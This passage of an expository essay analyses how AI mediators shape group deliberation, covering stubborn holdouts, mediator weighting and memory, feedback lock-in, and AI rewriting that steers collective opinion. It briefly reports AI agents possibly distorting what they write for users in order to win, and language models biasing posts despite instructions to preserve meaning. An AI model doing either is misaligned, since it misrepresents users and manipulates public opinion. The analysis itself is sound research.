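There is some evidence that real holdouts know more. Tian, Wang and Bullo describe Delphi experiments in which people who kept their estimates were more accurate than those who changed them, and more accurate than the group as a whole. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) reanalysed estimates by 144 people who answered questions before and after learning what others in their group of 12 had said. One question was the length of the border between Switzerland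 and Italy, which is 734 km. The group's collective estimate was 302 km. The estimate from people who had resisted the others' answers was 689 to 780 km, depending on how the analysis selected and weighted them, but a different method of identifying them gave only 422 to 512 km. People's declared confidence did not help improve the group's estimates.

Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information*, offer a less flattering explanation of the same pattern. In their experiment, 216 people estimated quantities such as the population of Tokyo, saw other people's estimates or an average of them, and answered again. When people moved less than the median, their first answers had been more accurate. But people tended to move least when they were already close to the average, and the average was usually fairly close to the truth. In the five-person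 example, the holdout who changes the outcome has an opinion far from everyone else's, so a general correlation between resistance and accuracy is little evidence about whether that holdout is right.

Como and colleagues ask which reliances people would choose if each cared only about the accuracy of their own final estimate. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changed their choice alone would end up worse off. The only strict equilibria have reliance proportional to αᵢvᵢ, so everyone ends at the informed benchmark. If people adjust one at a time, each choosing the best response to the others, they get there from any starting point. But each adjustment requires knowing the other people's accuracy and reliance, and participants in an anonymous process can see neither.

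The mediator is better placed because it has access to every revision. Tian, Wang and Bullo note that a moderator can calculate a person's reliance by dividing the distance they moved by the distance they could have moved. In the example, the fifth person moved 0.08 out of a possible 0.8, which gives 0.1. The mediator can then set its weights in proportion to βᵢ/vᵢ, so that influence depends only on accuracy and not on stubbornness. If all five people are equally accurate, the fifth person's mediator weight falls from 20% to 4.8%, and each person's influence in the limit is one fifth.

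This correction has two weaknesses. First, it requires knowing the variances, and a mediator that assumes everyone is equally accurate will discount the one expert in the group along with people who are merely stubborn. Second, it is correct only in the limit of many rounds. With the new weights, the first statement is 0.048 and the third is 0.082, while the plain average of the starting opinions is 0.2, so in a short deliberation the fifth person would get less than half the influence they were due.

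A consensus with low variance can still be biased. If the fifth person systematically overestimates, 56% of that bias survives in the consensus. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose estimates are biased, which it treats as the usual case. If all the biases point the same way, giving all the influence to the least biased people minimizes the collective bias. Biases in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if one person overestimates by 2 and another underestimates by 1, their collective bias is zero when the first has one third of the influence and the second has two thirds. To use this, a mediator would need to know each person's bias, perhaps from their answers to earlier questions in the same field that have since been resolved.

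### What two rounds can do

As in any connected network, one person with a reliance of zero eventually brings the whole group to that person's opinion, even if the mediator gives them no more weight than anyone else. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves the same result for a noisier model, in which people express random yes-or-no choices instead of exact opinions.

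How long does the takeover last in a group of 100? Suppose that 99 people start at 0 with a reliance of 0.5 and one immovable person stands at 1, all with a mediator weight of 0.01. If the 99 hold opinion x, the statement is 0.99x + 0.01, and in the next round they hold

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5(0.99x(t) + 0.01) = 0.995x(t) + 0.005.

Each round closes 0.5% of the remaining gap. After two rounds the 99 have moved to 0.00998, about 1% of the way, and closing half the gap takes about 138 rounds. This time grows in proportion to the group's size. With 1,000 people it is about 1,386 rounds. Five immovable people among the 100 would move the other 95 faster, but still only 5% of the way in two rounds and halfway in about 27.

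The theorem about the limit is true but irrelevant to most organised deliberations. Tessler and colleagues report that the process in the 2024 study of the Habermas Machine ended after the opinions and one round of critiques. If the five-person group stopped at the corresponding point, its final text would be the statement at 0.264, and the fifth person's share of it would be 26%, compared with 20% in the first draft and 56% in the limit. In a process this short, the mediator's weights determine most of the result, so an organiser worried about fairness should look at them first.

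Open-ended processes, by contrast, leave time for a slow drift. Discussions between the AI agents on *Habermolt* have no rounds and no automatic end, and every new or edited contribution triggers a new count. But the platform chooses its statement by ranking, not averaging, so these formulas do not carry over directly.

### Anchored people

Low reliance describes somebody who moves slowly but never looks back, unlike the anchored people in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. When anchored people hear only the mediator, their rule is

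xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)m(t).

To find where the statement settles, average both sides with the mediator weights and set m(t+1) = m(t) = m*. The terms without λ cancel, and what remains is

m* = (α₁λ₁x₁(0) + … + αₙλₙxₙ(0)) / (α₁λ₁ + … + αₙλₙ).

The statement converges to an average of the starting opinions, each weighted by α times λ, provided that at least one person with a positive mediator weight has some anchoring. It converges quickly if people are strongly anchored, because each round multiplies the remaining distance by one minus the average anchoring.

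If the four people at 0 have an anchoring of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.9, their first revision is the same as before, to 0.1 and 0.92, and the second statement is again 0.264. The anchored group's statement then rises to 0.291 and settles at 0.310, so the fifth person's share is 31% instead of 56%. The four end at 0.155 and the fifth at 0.931. Nobody holds the position the final statement expresses, and more than three quarters of the original disagreement remains.

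An organiser therefore cannot tell from a single revision whether a participant is slow or anchored. The second revision shows the difference, because the four move on to 0.182 in the slow case but only to 0.132 in the anchored case.

Real people are probably a mixture. Suppose they give a share λ to their starting opinion and divide the rest between the statement, which gets a fraction β of it, and their current opinion. Their influence on the final statement is then proportional to αλ/(λ + β − λβ). This formula covers both results, since influence is proportional to αλ when β is 1, and approaches proportionality to α/β when λ is the same for everyone and close to zero.

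Anchoring also protects a group against a lone holdout. With equal mediator weights, one person with an anchoring of 1 among 99 with an anchoring of 0.5 gets a 2% share of the statement. If the 99 have an anchoring of only 0.01, the holdout's share is about 50%. The holdout determines the whole statement only if everyone else has an anchoring of 0 and so eventually abandons their initial opinion.

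For accuracy, the condition is that λᵢ is proportional to 1/(αᵢvᵢ), which makes the statement equal the informed benchmark. With equal mediator weights, this means better-informed people are more firmly anchored to their starting opinions. However, each person's private opinion then has a larger expected error than the statement, because it mixes the best available estimate with their own starting opinion.

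Gudiño-Rosero's simulated lawmakers are the limiting case in which everyone has an anchoring of 1. Their positions stay fixed throughout the deliberation while the mediator drafts new statements from their evaluations, so any change in the text comes from the mediator's search for better wording, not from persuasion.

### Constant weights, one question, honest reports

All of this assumes that people's reliance stays the same from round to round. Experiments give good reason to doubt that, though their results conflict on the direction of the change. Jayles and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an average than to the separate estimates behind it, and more still when they knew that the average summarised several people, though this effect levelled off at about three to five people. They also gave an average more weight the further it was from their own estimate. In the fitted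 model, people moved roughly 36% of the way towards an average close to their own estimate and about half the way towards one ten times higher. By contrast, *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports that influence was strongest at intermediate distances and that people mostly kept their opinion when they felt more confident than the other person. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, people gave more weight to peers who already agreed with them. If that holds for a mediator's statement too, the people furthest from it would be the hardest to move, and the α/β formula with an average reliance would understate their influence.

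People also differ widely in how much weight they give the group's answers. Madirolas and de Polavieja fitted an average weight of 0.53, but the individual weights peaked near 0 and near 1. A few people moved away from the group, which no averaging rule allows.

*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) argues that models should let people become more stubborn with time. This can prevent a takeover. If the 99 people in the earlier example halve their reliance after every round, the immovable person moves them no more than about 1% of the way, however many rounds there are.

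What people carry over from one deliberation to the next can make influence more or less equal. In one model from *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), people begin each new discussion with their final opinions from the last one, which become their new anchors. If the anchored group of five does this, and every discussion runs until it settles, long-run influence becomes proportional to αλ/(1 − λ). The lasting disagreement disappears over a series of discussions, and the fifth person's influence rises from 31% to 69%. In *Modification of Social Dominance in Social Networks* (2017), people instead reset the weight on their own opinion after each topic to the influence they have just had. For the original five, with equal mediator weights, the fifth person's influence would then fall from 56% on the first topic to 33%, 24% and 21% on the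 next three, and approach an equal share.

The restriction to one question is easier to lift mathematically. Acemoglu and colleagues note that learning on several dimensions proceeds separately along each, and the same holds for the formulas here. But people may be equally stubborn on every question even though their expertise varies. Suppose the fifth person knows more than the others about what a flood barrier would cost and less about how often the river floods. If their reliance is 0.1 on both questions, the first and last rows of the variance table both apply, and the group gains a little accuracy on the cost and loses a lot on the flood frequency. A single set of mediator weights cannot correct both.

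The assumption of honest reports is perhaps the most fragile, because the formulas also show how to exploit the mediator. Suppose that four people report 0.3 and the fifth really thinks 0.5. By reporting 1 instead of 0.5, the fifth person raises the first statement from 0.34 to 0.44. Over many rounds, a simpler tactic is to keep submitting the same opinion. Someone who is privately persuaded by the discussion but keeps reporting their first view has as much influence as someone who cannot be persuaded. *Habermolt* raises a related worry that the aim of winning could distort what its AI agents, which both write and rank candidate statements, write on their users' behalf.

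A mediator that discounts people who do not move would invite another tactic. The fifth person could report 1 in the first round and their real opinion, 0.5, in the second. By the moderator's formula, they would have moved 0.5 out of a possible 0.56, a reliance of 0.89, and would look like one of the most open-minded people in the group without having changed their mind.

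## A mediator that learns from the opinions it has shaped

Participants in a real deliberation usually talk to colleagues, relatives and one another as well as to the mediator. When the mediator next asks for their views, their answers reflect both those conversations and the mediator's last statement. The same happens on a larger scale when a company retrains a language model on text by people who have been using it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, is mainly about this retraining loop, but its model also fits a deliberation, with rounds in place of retraining cycles.

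### The update equations

The model combines the DeGroot rule with a mediator that has a memory. In each round the mediator takes a reading of current opinions, the same weighted average m(t) as before, and mixes it with its previous output a(t):

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t).

Here ρ is the memory. With ρ = 0.9 the mediator keeps 90% of its last output and takes 10% from the new reading, so a high ρ means slow updating. People divide their attention between the mediator and each other:

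xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)) + βᵢa(t).

In the first round, unlike later ones, people talk among themselves without having seen any output from the mediator, which reads their starting opinions. After that round, the mediator holds m(0) and the people hold Wx(0), where W is the table of listening weights. Everyone, including the mediator, then converges to a single opinion if the network would reach a consensus on its own, ρ lies between 0 and 1, everybody keeps listening to other people, and at least one person gives the mediator some weight.

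### The consensus, term by term

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the consensus in closed form:

x* = (α + zW)x(0) / (1 + z₁ + … + zₙ), with z = (1 − ρ)α(I − (I − B)W)⁻¹.

B is a table with everyone's reliance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula follows in a few lines from the eigenvector argument for ordinary networks. We treat the mediator as one more member of the network, set its influence to 1, and let z be the row of everyone else's influences relative to the mediator's. A person gains influence from the mediator, which gives them a weight of (1 − ρ)αᵢ, and from other people, who give them a share of the attention left after relying on the mediator. So z = (1 − ρ)α + z(I − B)W, and solving for z gives the expression above. These influences apply to the opinions held after the first round, when the mediator has αx(0) and the people have Wx(0).

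The first term, α, is therefore the mediator's reading of the starting opinions, before it has influenced anybody. The second term, zW, covers everything people carry forward through conversation. Expanding the inverse shows that an opinion can reach the mediator directly, after one more conversation, after two, and so on. Each listener passes the opinion on only in proportion to the attention they don't give to the mediator. A long memory makes every zᵢ small, so conversation counts for less. The division makes the influences add up to 1.

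If everyone has the same reliance β, the z's add up to (1 − ρ)/β, and the first reading accounts for β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the consensus. When reliance β and memory ρ are both 0.5, the first reading accounts for half.

The formula also extends the α/β result for people who hear only the mediator. Their influence becomes proportional to α/β + α/(1 − ρ), and the second term doesn't depend on reliance. In the earlier group of five, the person who was hard to move had 56% of the influence. With the one-round delay before people see the output, a memory of 0.5 reduces this to 43%, and a memory of 0.9 reduces it to 29%.

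### A majority and a minority

To get sharper results, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into two "islands", a majority and a minority, which could be ideological camps, regions or demographic groups. Homophily, h, is the chance that two people in the same group are connected divided by the chance that two people in different groups are.

Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and h = 3. A member of the majority then has 2 × 3 = 6 contacts within the group for every contact outside it, so they give 6/7 of their attention to their own side. A member of the minority gives 3/5. If the whole majority starts at 1 and the whole minority at 0, the consensus equals the majority's combined influence, and the learning gap is the distance between that influence and the majority's fair share of 0.667. These worked figures, like the others in this section, come from putting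 numbers into the paper's formulas.

With no mediator, the majority's influence is 0.737. The next table adds a mediator, with everyone's reliance at 0.5 and a memory of 0.5.

| Mediator weight on the majority | Majority's influence | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.737 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| 67% | 0.691 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.843 | 0.176 |

In the third row, the mediator weights each group by its size, but the majority still has too much influence. The half of the consensus based on the mediator's first reading gives the majority exactly 0.667. The half based on its later reading gives the majority 0.716, because conversation within the larger group has already tilted the opinions it reads. To produce the fair share, the mediator would have to put 62.9% of its weight on the majority, slightly less than the majority's share of the population.

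Any weight between 52% and 73.7% beats having no mediator. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a range exists for every two-island population whose homophily and reliance are known. Opinions also converge quickly. With a weight of 67%, the majority is at 0.700, the minority at 0.676 and the mediator at 0.690 after three rounds. The limit is therefore a fair guide even to a short deliberation, which was not true of the slow takeovers by stubborn participants.

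### Weighting towards one side

When both groups rely on the mediator equally, the majority's final influence always lies between the weight the mediator gives it and the influence it would have without a mediator. In the example, the mediator's weight counts for 65% of the result and the influence without a mediator for 35%. More segregation raises the majority's influence without a mediator, because the majority hears even less from the minority. It also moves the result closer to the mediator's weight, because groups that hardly speak to each other influence each other mainly through the mediator.

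If the mediator puts too much weight on the majority, both changes widen the learning gap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the weight exceeds r²/(r² + 1), where r is the ratio of the group sizes, the mediator always increases the gap, and the gap grows steadily with homophily. For a majority of two to one, this threshold is 80%. Without a mediator, the majority's influence could approach but not exceed that same level, however segregated the population. At a weight of 90%, the gap of 0.176 rises to 0.212 when h is 10 and to 0.227 when h is 40.

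Favouring the minority works as a correction only within limits. The paper's Proposition 3 covers mediators that give the majority less than half the weight, in populations with low reliance. The next table uses a weight of 40% on the majority, a reliance of 0.1 and a memory of 0.5.

| Homophily (h) | Majority's influence, no mediator | Majority's influence, with mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.674 | 0.627 |
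| 3 | 0.737 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.630 |
| 40 | 0.794 | 0.528 |

At h = 1.1 the two groups mix almost freely and the majority has hardly any excess influence to correct, so the mediator overshoots. At h = 3 and h = 10 it offsets a real distortion and brings the result closer to 0.667. At h = 40 it overshoots again because its own weights dominate the outcome. In this example the mediator helps when h is between about 1.5 and 34. Anyone choosing the 40% weight to help an underrepresented group would need at least a rough idea of how segregated the population was.

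### The speed threshold

In practice, nobody knows h or everyone's reliance exactly. Theorem 2, the paper's main result, therefore uses a harder test, in which a mediator weight must reduce the learning gap for every level of homophily in some range and for every combination of reliance in the two groups. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the mediator updates quickly, with memory below a threshold ρ*, no range of weights passes this test, but above ρ* some range does.

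The theorem assumes strong segregation. The bottom of the homophily range must be more than twice the ratio of the group sizes, and the top must be more than 20 times that ratio. For a two-to-one majority, these thresholds are 4 and 40. At h = 40, minority members give 95% of their attention to their own side and majority members give 99%. The paper describes these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. The example with h = 3 lies outside them.

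The proof shows only that ρ*, the minimum share of its output the mediator can keep each round and still change slowly enough, is at least 0.5. For a majority of two to one, the paper's bounds put ρ* at about 0.98 or higher, so the mediator could replace no more than about 2% of its output in each round. Hardly any mediator that drafts a fresh statement from the latest responses would change that slowly.

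Acemoglu and colleagues explain the result by feedback. Homophily has already distorted current opinions, and a fast mediator returns the distortion to the people it came from. That is part of the story, but their formulas also show that feedback and homophily are not enough. Suppose that both groups have the same reliance and the mediator weights them by size. The majority's final influence then lies between 0.667 and its influence without a mediator, so the gap shrinks at any speed and any level of homophily. The impossibility needs unequal reliance, as in these cases with h = 40, a memory of 0.5 and a weight of 67% on the majority:

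| Majority's reliance | Minority's reliance | Majority's influence |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | No mediator | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.674 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.863 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.440 |

A group that mostly ignores the mediator keeps its opinion, while the other group absorbs that opinion through the mediator's output. This is the α/β effect between groups instead of individuals. In the more extreme cases the theorem allows, if the majority ignored the mediator almost completely, a weight on the majority above about 13% would make things worse. If the majority relied on it almost completely and the minority hardly at all, any weight below about 89% would make things worse. No single weight avoids the harm in both cases.

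The theorem is therefore a more serious warning for a public chatbot than for an organised deliberation. A chatbot's provider may know little about which communities rely on it and how much. An organiser with a list of participants and a record of every revision can estimate each group's reliance and rule out most of the extreme combinations.

### The first reading becomes permanent

Slow updating has a drawback that is not obvious from the theorem. As ρ approaches 1, every zᵢ in the formula goes to zero, so the consensus becomes αx(0), the mediator's first reading. The table shows the majority's influence in the earlier example with h = 3 and reliance of 0.5.

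| Memory (ρ) | Share of consensus from first reading | 50% weight on majority | 67% weight | 90% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.607 | 0.698 | 0.826 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.583 | 0.691 | 0.843 |
| 0.9 | 83% | 0.528 | 0.675 | 0.881 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.503 | 0.668 | 0.898 |

With weights in proportion to group size, slower updating brings the result steadily closer to 0.667. With a weight of 90%, slower updating increases the majority's excess, and with a weight of 50%, it moves the majority further below its fair share. A fast mediator with the 50% weight, at ρ = 0.1, does slightly better than no mediator because conversation keeps correcting it, while a slow one does clearly worse. An organiser would therefore have to get the weights right before slowing the updates.

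A memory of 0.98 gives the first reading 96% of the consensus in this example. A mediator that slow learns very little from the opinions it has shaped, because it takes one weighted poll before the discussion has spread anybody's errors and then repeats the result. This looks attractive in the model because people get no new information after the start, so a mediator that ignores later opinions misses nothing. In a real deliberation, somebody may find in the third round that the budget figures everyone was using are wrong, and a mediator with a memory of 0.98 would need 34 rounds to replace half of its output. To protect against the spread of errors without this delay, an organiser could store the answers people give before any discussion and show their properly weighted average alongside the current statement.

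Slow updating also doesn't permanently protect a group against somebody who never changes their opinion. The model doesn't include such people, since everyone in it keeps listening to others. If one is added, the group eventually converges to that person's opinion for any memory below 1, though memory can delay this greatly. In the earlier group of 100 people who hear only the mediator, one immovable person needed about 138 rounds to bring the rest halfway to their opinion. With a memory of 0.98, it takes about 3,600 rounds.

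### One mediator or several

The paper's last results compare a single global mediator with local ones that specialise. The model now has two topics, and each island has first-hand information about only one of them. For example, a city might know about its hospitals and the surrounding villages about their farms. On each topic, the informed island's opinions start at 1, which is also the benchmark, and the uninformed island's start at 0. Ideally, then, the informed island would have all the influence on its own topic.

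A local mediator reads only the opinions of the group informed about its topic. Everyone can see its output, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the informed group relies on it more than the other group. They prove that local mediators then reduce the learning gap on both topics, at any updating speed. They also prove that replacing the local mediators with one global mediator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

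The next table shows the informed group's influence on each topic, with the same sizes, homophily and memory as before. The local mediators have a reliance of 0.5 in the informed group and 0.3 in the other, while the global mediator has a reliance of 0.5 in both.

| Arrangement | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| One global mediator, 67% weight on majority | 0.691 | 0.309 |
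| Two local mediators | 0.901 | 0.704 |

The global mediator uses the same weights on both topics, so the majority has the same influence on both, and the two numbers in its row must add up to 1. The local mediators' numbers always add up to more than 1, so at least one of them must be higher than the corresponding number for the global mediator.

The global mediator does worse because it applies one set of weights to every topic. The theorem would not apply to a single system that gave more weight to villagers on farming and to city residents on hospitals, so separate mediators are not mathematically necessary. The local mediators also benefit from starting with information about who is informed about what. In practice somebody has to supply that information, and on a contested question the groups may disagree about it.

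The global mediator's disadvantage also depends on how the model treats uninformed people. They start with an opinion of 0, which the mediator averages in as if it were evidence. Its disadvantage would be much smaller if it could leave out people who had no view yet, as in the earlier model of networks with uninformed members. A deliberation platform can do this in part by offering a "don't know" option.

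### What the learning gap measures

All these comparisons use the plain average as the benchmark because they assume that everybody's starting information is equally good. Placing one group at 1 and the other at 0 makes the learning gap a measure of misplaced influence, but it can exaggerate the stakes. The actual error in the consensus is the misplaced influence multiplied by the difference between the two groups' starting averages. If the groups start at 0.6 and 0.5, the worst gap in the first table falls from 0.176 to less than 0.02.

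On a factual question with independent, unbiased estimates, the averages of two large groups would be close together. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) instead measures the variance of the group's final estimate. In an example with 200 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, all equally accurate, the variance without a mediator is 2.2% higher than under the informed benchmark. With a mediator, it is 0.3% higher when the majority gets 67% of the weight, 3.1% higher at 50% and 14% higher at 90%. By this measure, even the most biased mediator in the example does only moderate damage.

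Misplaced influence does more harm when the two groups' averages differ for a lasting reason, such as members of the same group making the same mistakes. But then the equal-signals assumption fails, and the benchmark changes. If each group has one large shared error, and the two errors are independent and of the same typical size, the best weights are close to half and half, even though one group has twice as many members. If we count only the shared errors and set the variance of each to 1, the variance of the consensus is 0.51 with a mediator weight of 50%, 0.57 with 67%, 0.61 with no mediator and 0.73 with 90%. The 50% weight is now the best of these options, although it was worse than having no mediator when measured by the learning gap.

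An organiser who tunes the mediator to population shares is therefore assuming that errors are mostly individual. On questions without a true value, that assumption doesn't apply, and the choice of weights is a matter of fairness.

### When reliance is not fixed

The model holds reliance on the mediator fixed, whatever the mediator outputs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI when they do not know how it generates its advice. The 377 participants each looked at up to 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. They revised most when the recommendation contradicted a firm belief, and often did not revise at all when it agreed with them. After an "over 21"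 recommendation, average revisions were indistinguishable from zero among participants whose initial estimate was above about 62%.

The experiment partly supports averaging models. A rule in which people shift a fixed fraction of the way towards one representative belief predicted the average answers better than a modified version of Bayes' rule. But no constant level of reliance explains why people stop moving once the AI agrees with them. If people reacted to group statements in the same way, a statement close to the majority's view would move the minority and leave the majority where it was. In the earlier table, this combination of low majority reliance and high minority reliance gave the majority 86% of the influence. However, a verdict on a photograph is very different from a group statement about policy, and the AI in the experiment had not learned from the participants' own answers.

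Reliance can also spread from person to person. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates agents that learn how far to trust an AI. The measure of overreliance was 0.30 to 0.31 without feedback from other agents' behaviour and about 0.51 with it, whether the network was random or had a few highly connected hubs. Learning from peers also made agents' levels of trust much more alike. This convergence would help with the speed threshold, since the impossibility depends on groups relying on the AI to very different degrees. One set of weights would more easily serve a population that trusts the AI too much, but evenly, than one whose groups differ widely in their trust.

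The information people bring may change too. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who make less effort to learn when AI advice is good, so over time there is less human knowledge to pool. In that model, better pooling of what people know always raises welfare. This is compatible with a mediator doing harm through how it weights opinions, because the harm in their model comes from people having less to contribute.

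### A loop that ignores fresh evidence

People in the Acemoglu model receive information only once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a steady supply of new evidence may not correct distortion. In its model, everyone makes a new, independent measurement of the unknown quantity in every round. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own evidence.

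Unlike in the DeGroot rule, people weight each opinion by how confident its holder is. They treat the AI's confidence as independent support for their view, although part of that confidence came from them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the product of the number of people, the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI. If this product is at most 1, everyone learns the truth, but if it is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value.

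With 100 people, trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly on the boundary. At 0.2 the product is 4, and the group's confidence roughly doubles every round. After ten rounds it has grown about a thousandfold, while the evidence has grown only tenfold. New measurements then have almost no effect, and errors in the early measurements stay in the consensus.

A larger population may not make the condition easier to meet because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people may trust each contribution less as the group grows. The condition also requires that people never notice the AI is repeating them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes earlier work on a related problem, Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off on average. When people copied from an AI, the paradox disappeared once they could override the AI and learn for themselves after a failed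 copy.

Evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. On moral, political and religious subjects, the range of concepts in users' messages narrowed over time in GPT-4 conversations and widened in GPT-3.5 ones. The trend turned downwards each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one. But when they followed individual heavy users, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and they treat the evidence as preliminary.

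The paper also reports a simulation in which 100 agents, all simulated by a small language model, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own beliefs. On each of four topics, the agents' beliefs converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, their average belief started near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. Averaging with roughly equal weights would have kept it near the middle, so the language models in the loop probably shifted the beliefs upward.

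## A mediator with its own leaning

In the last simulation, the language models moved the group's average to a place that averaging with roughly equal weights would not have reached. A mediator can do this by changing opinions slightly as it passes them on. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues analyse the effect in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. In their model, an AI system sits between the members of a social network and rewrites every opinion before anyone else sees it, much as a platform's writing assistant polishes a post before publication. If a person's opinion is x, the others perceive

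kx + (1 − k)ν.

The leaning ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls everything it rewrites, and the only opinion it leaves unchanged. The fidelity k (m in the paper) is the weight of the original opinion in the rewritten one. With a fidelity of 0.9 and a leaning of 0.7, an opinion of 0.2 becomes 0.25 and an opinion of 0.9 becomes 0.88. This pull can occur without anyone intending it, since the language models that the team tested had instructions to preserve the user's meaning, but their edits still pulled posts in consistent directions on most topics.

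### An unseen contact who never moves

People in the model follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, but they respond to the rewritten opinions instead of the originals:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)k(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)) + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − k)ν.

The three weights λᵢ, (1 − λᵢ)k and (1 − λᵢ)(1 − k) add up to 1, so each person is still averaging, but the average now includes one more contact, whose opinion is always the AI's leaning, ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this contact an "invisible neighbor". With an anchoring of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.9, each person puts 10% of their weight on their own starting opinion, 81% on other people and 9% on the AI's leaning. The invisible neighbor resembles the immovable participants of earlier sections, except that it reaches everybody directly and nobody chose to listen to it.

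The opinions converge to a single fixed point from any start, because each round multiplies the largest remaining distance by at most k(1 − λ), where λ is the lowest anchoring in the group. The fixed point is

x̃ = (I − kC)⁻¹(Λx(0) + (1 − k)ν(I − Λ)**1**), with C = (I − Λ)W.

Λ is a table with everyone's anchoring on its diagonal, and **1** is a list of ones. Setting k to 1 removes the AI and gives the ordinary fixed point x*. The difference between the two is

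x̃ − x* = (1 − k)(I − kC)⁻¹(I − Λ)(ν**1** − Wx*).

The last bracket is the difference between the AI's leaning and what each person would have ended up hearing without the AI. If the leaning is higher for everybody, every final opinion is higher than it would have been without the AI. In the earlier example of three people in a line with an anchoring of 0.2, the final opinions were 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50. An AI with a fidelity of 0.9 and a leaning of 0.7 raises them to 0.45, 0.65 and 0.55.

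### How a small bias grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this final shift with the AI's one-off bias, the average change from passing everyone's starting opinion through the AI once. If the starting average is x̄, this bias is B = (1 − k)(ν − x̄).

Their amplification result needs two conditions. Everyone must have the same anchoring, and everyone must receive as much attention in total as they give, as when friends influence each other equally. Under the second condition, listening to one another leaves the group's average unchanged, so only the AI and people's anchoring can move it. Call the final shift in the average D. At the fixed point, people perceive a shift of kD, left over from the bias of earlier rounds, plus a fresh dose of B. They pass on a share 1 − λ of both, so D = (1 − λ)(kD + B). Solving for D gives

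D = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − k)).

With an anchoring of 0.1, a fidelity of 0.9, a leaning of 0.7 and a starting average of 0.4, the one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The amplification factor is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7, so the final shift is about 0.14 and the average ends at 0.54. If an average above 0.5 counts as a yes, the group would move from no to yes. The average is 0.449 after two rounds and passes 0.5 in the sixth, so a short process would end well before the group changed sides.

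The factor is above 1 whenever k(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which at a fidelity of 0.9 requires anchoring below about 0.47. The factor is 1.9 at an anchoring of 0.3 and 0.9 at an anchoring of 0.5, so people this firmly anchored end up with slightly less than the one-off bias.

A large factor does not imply a large shift. The next table keeps the anchoring at 0.1 and varies the fidelity.

| Fidelity (k) | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Final shift |
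|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 8.3 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.245 |

The most faithful AI has the highest factor but does the least damage. Each further rewrite preserves almost all of its bias, so more of it accumulates, but the bias starts small. The difficult cases for an auditor are in the middle of the table, where a bias that looks tolerable in a single edit grows into a shift large enough to change a decision.

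### Simulations on real networks

A real social network meets neither condition, since a celebrity receives far more attention than they give. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated the process on part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. In the case they report in most detail, the topic was abortion, and an AI edited everything that 60% of users expressed. They ran each simulation for 100 steps, with and without AI, and compared the final average opinions. The average always shifted in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were weakly anchored and when opinion was almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring the smaller side. Simulations on parts of the Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

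Two of the inputs were measured. The follower links came from real accounts, and the rewriting rule came from human-written texts edited by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. A set of classifiers scored the opinion in each text before and after editing, and the rule was a nonlinear curve fitted to those scores. The team assumed the rest, drawing starting opinions at random around 0.25 and 0.75, drawing each user's anchoring around a chosen average, and choosing the share of users with the AI. Follower links also don't measure how much one user sways another, and nobody has checked whether these users actually average opinions.

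So 8.9 is the top of a range that depends mostly on assumptions about anchoring. In the linear formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, however faithful the AI is. A factor of 8.9 requires an anchoring λ of about 0.1 or less, and at λ = 0.3 the factor is at most 2.3.

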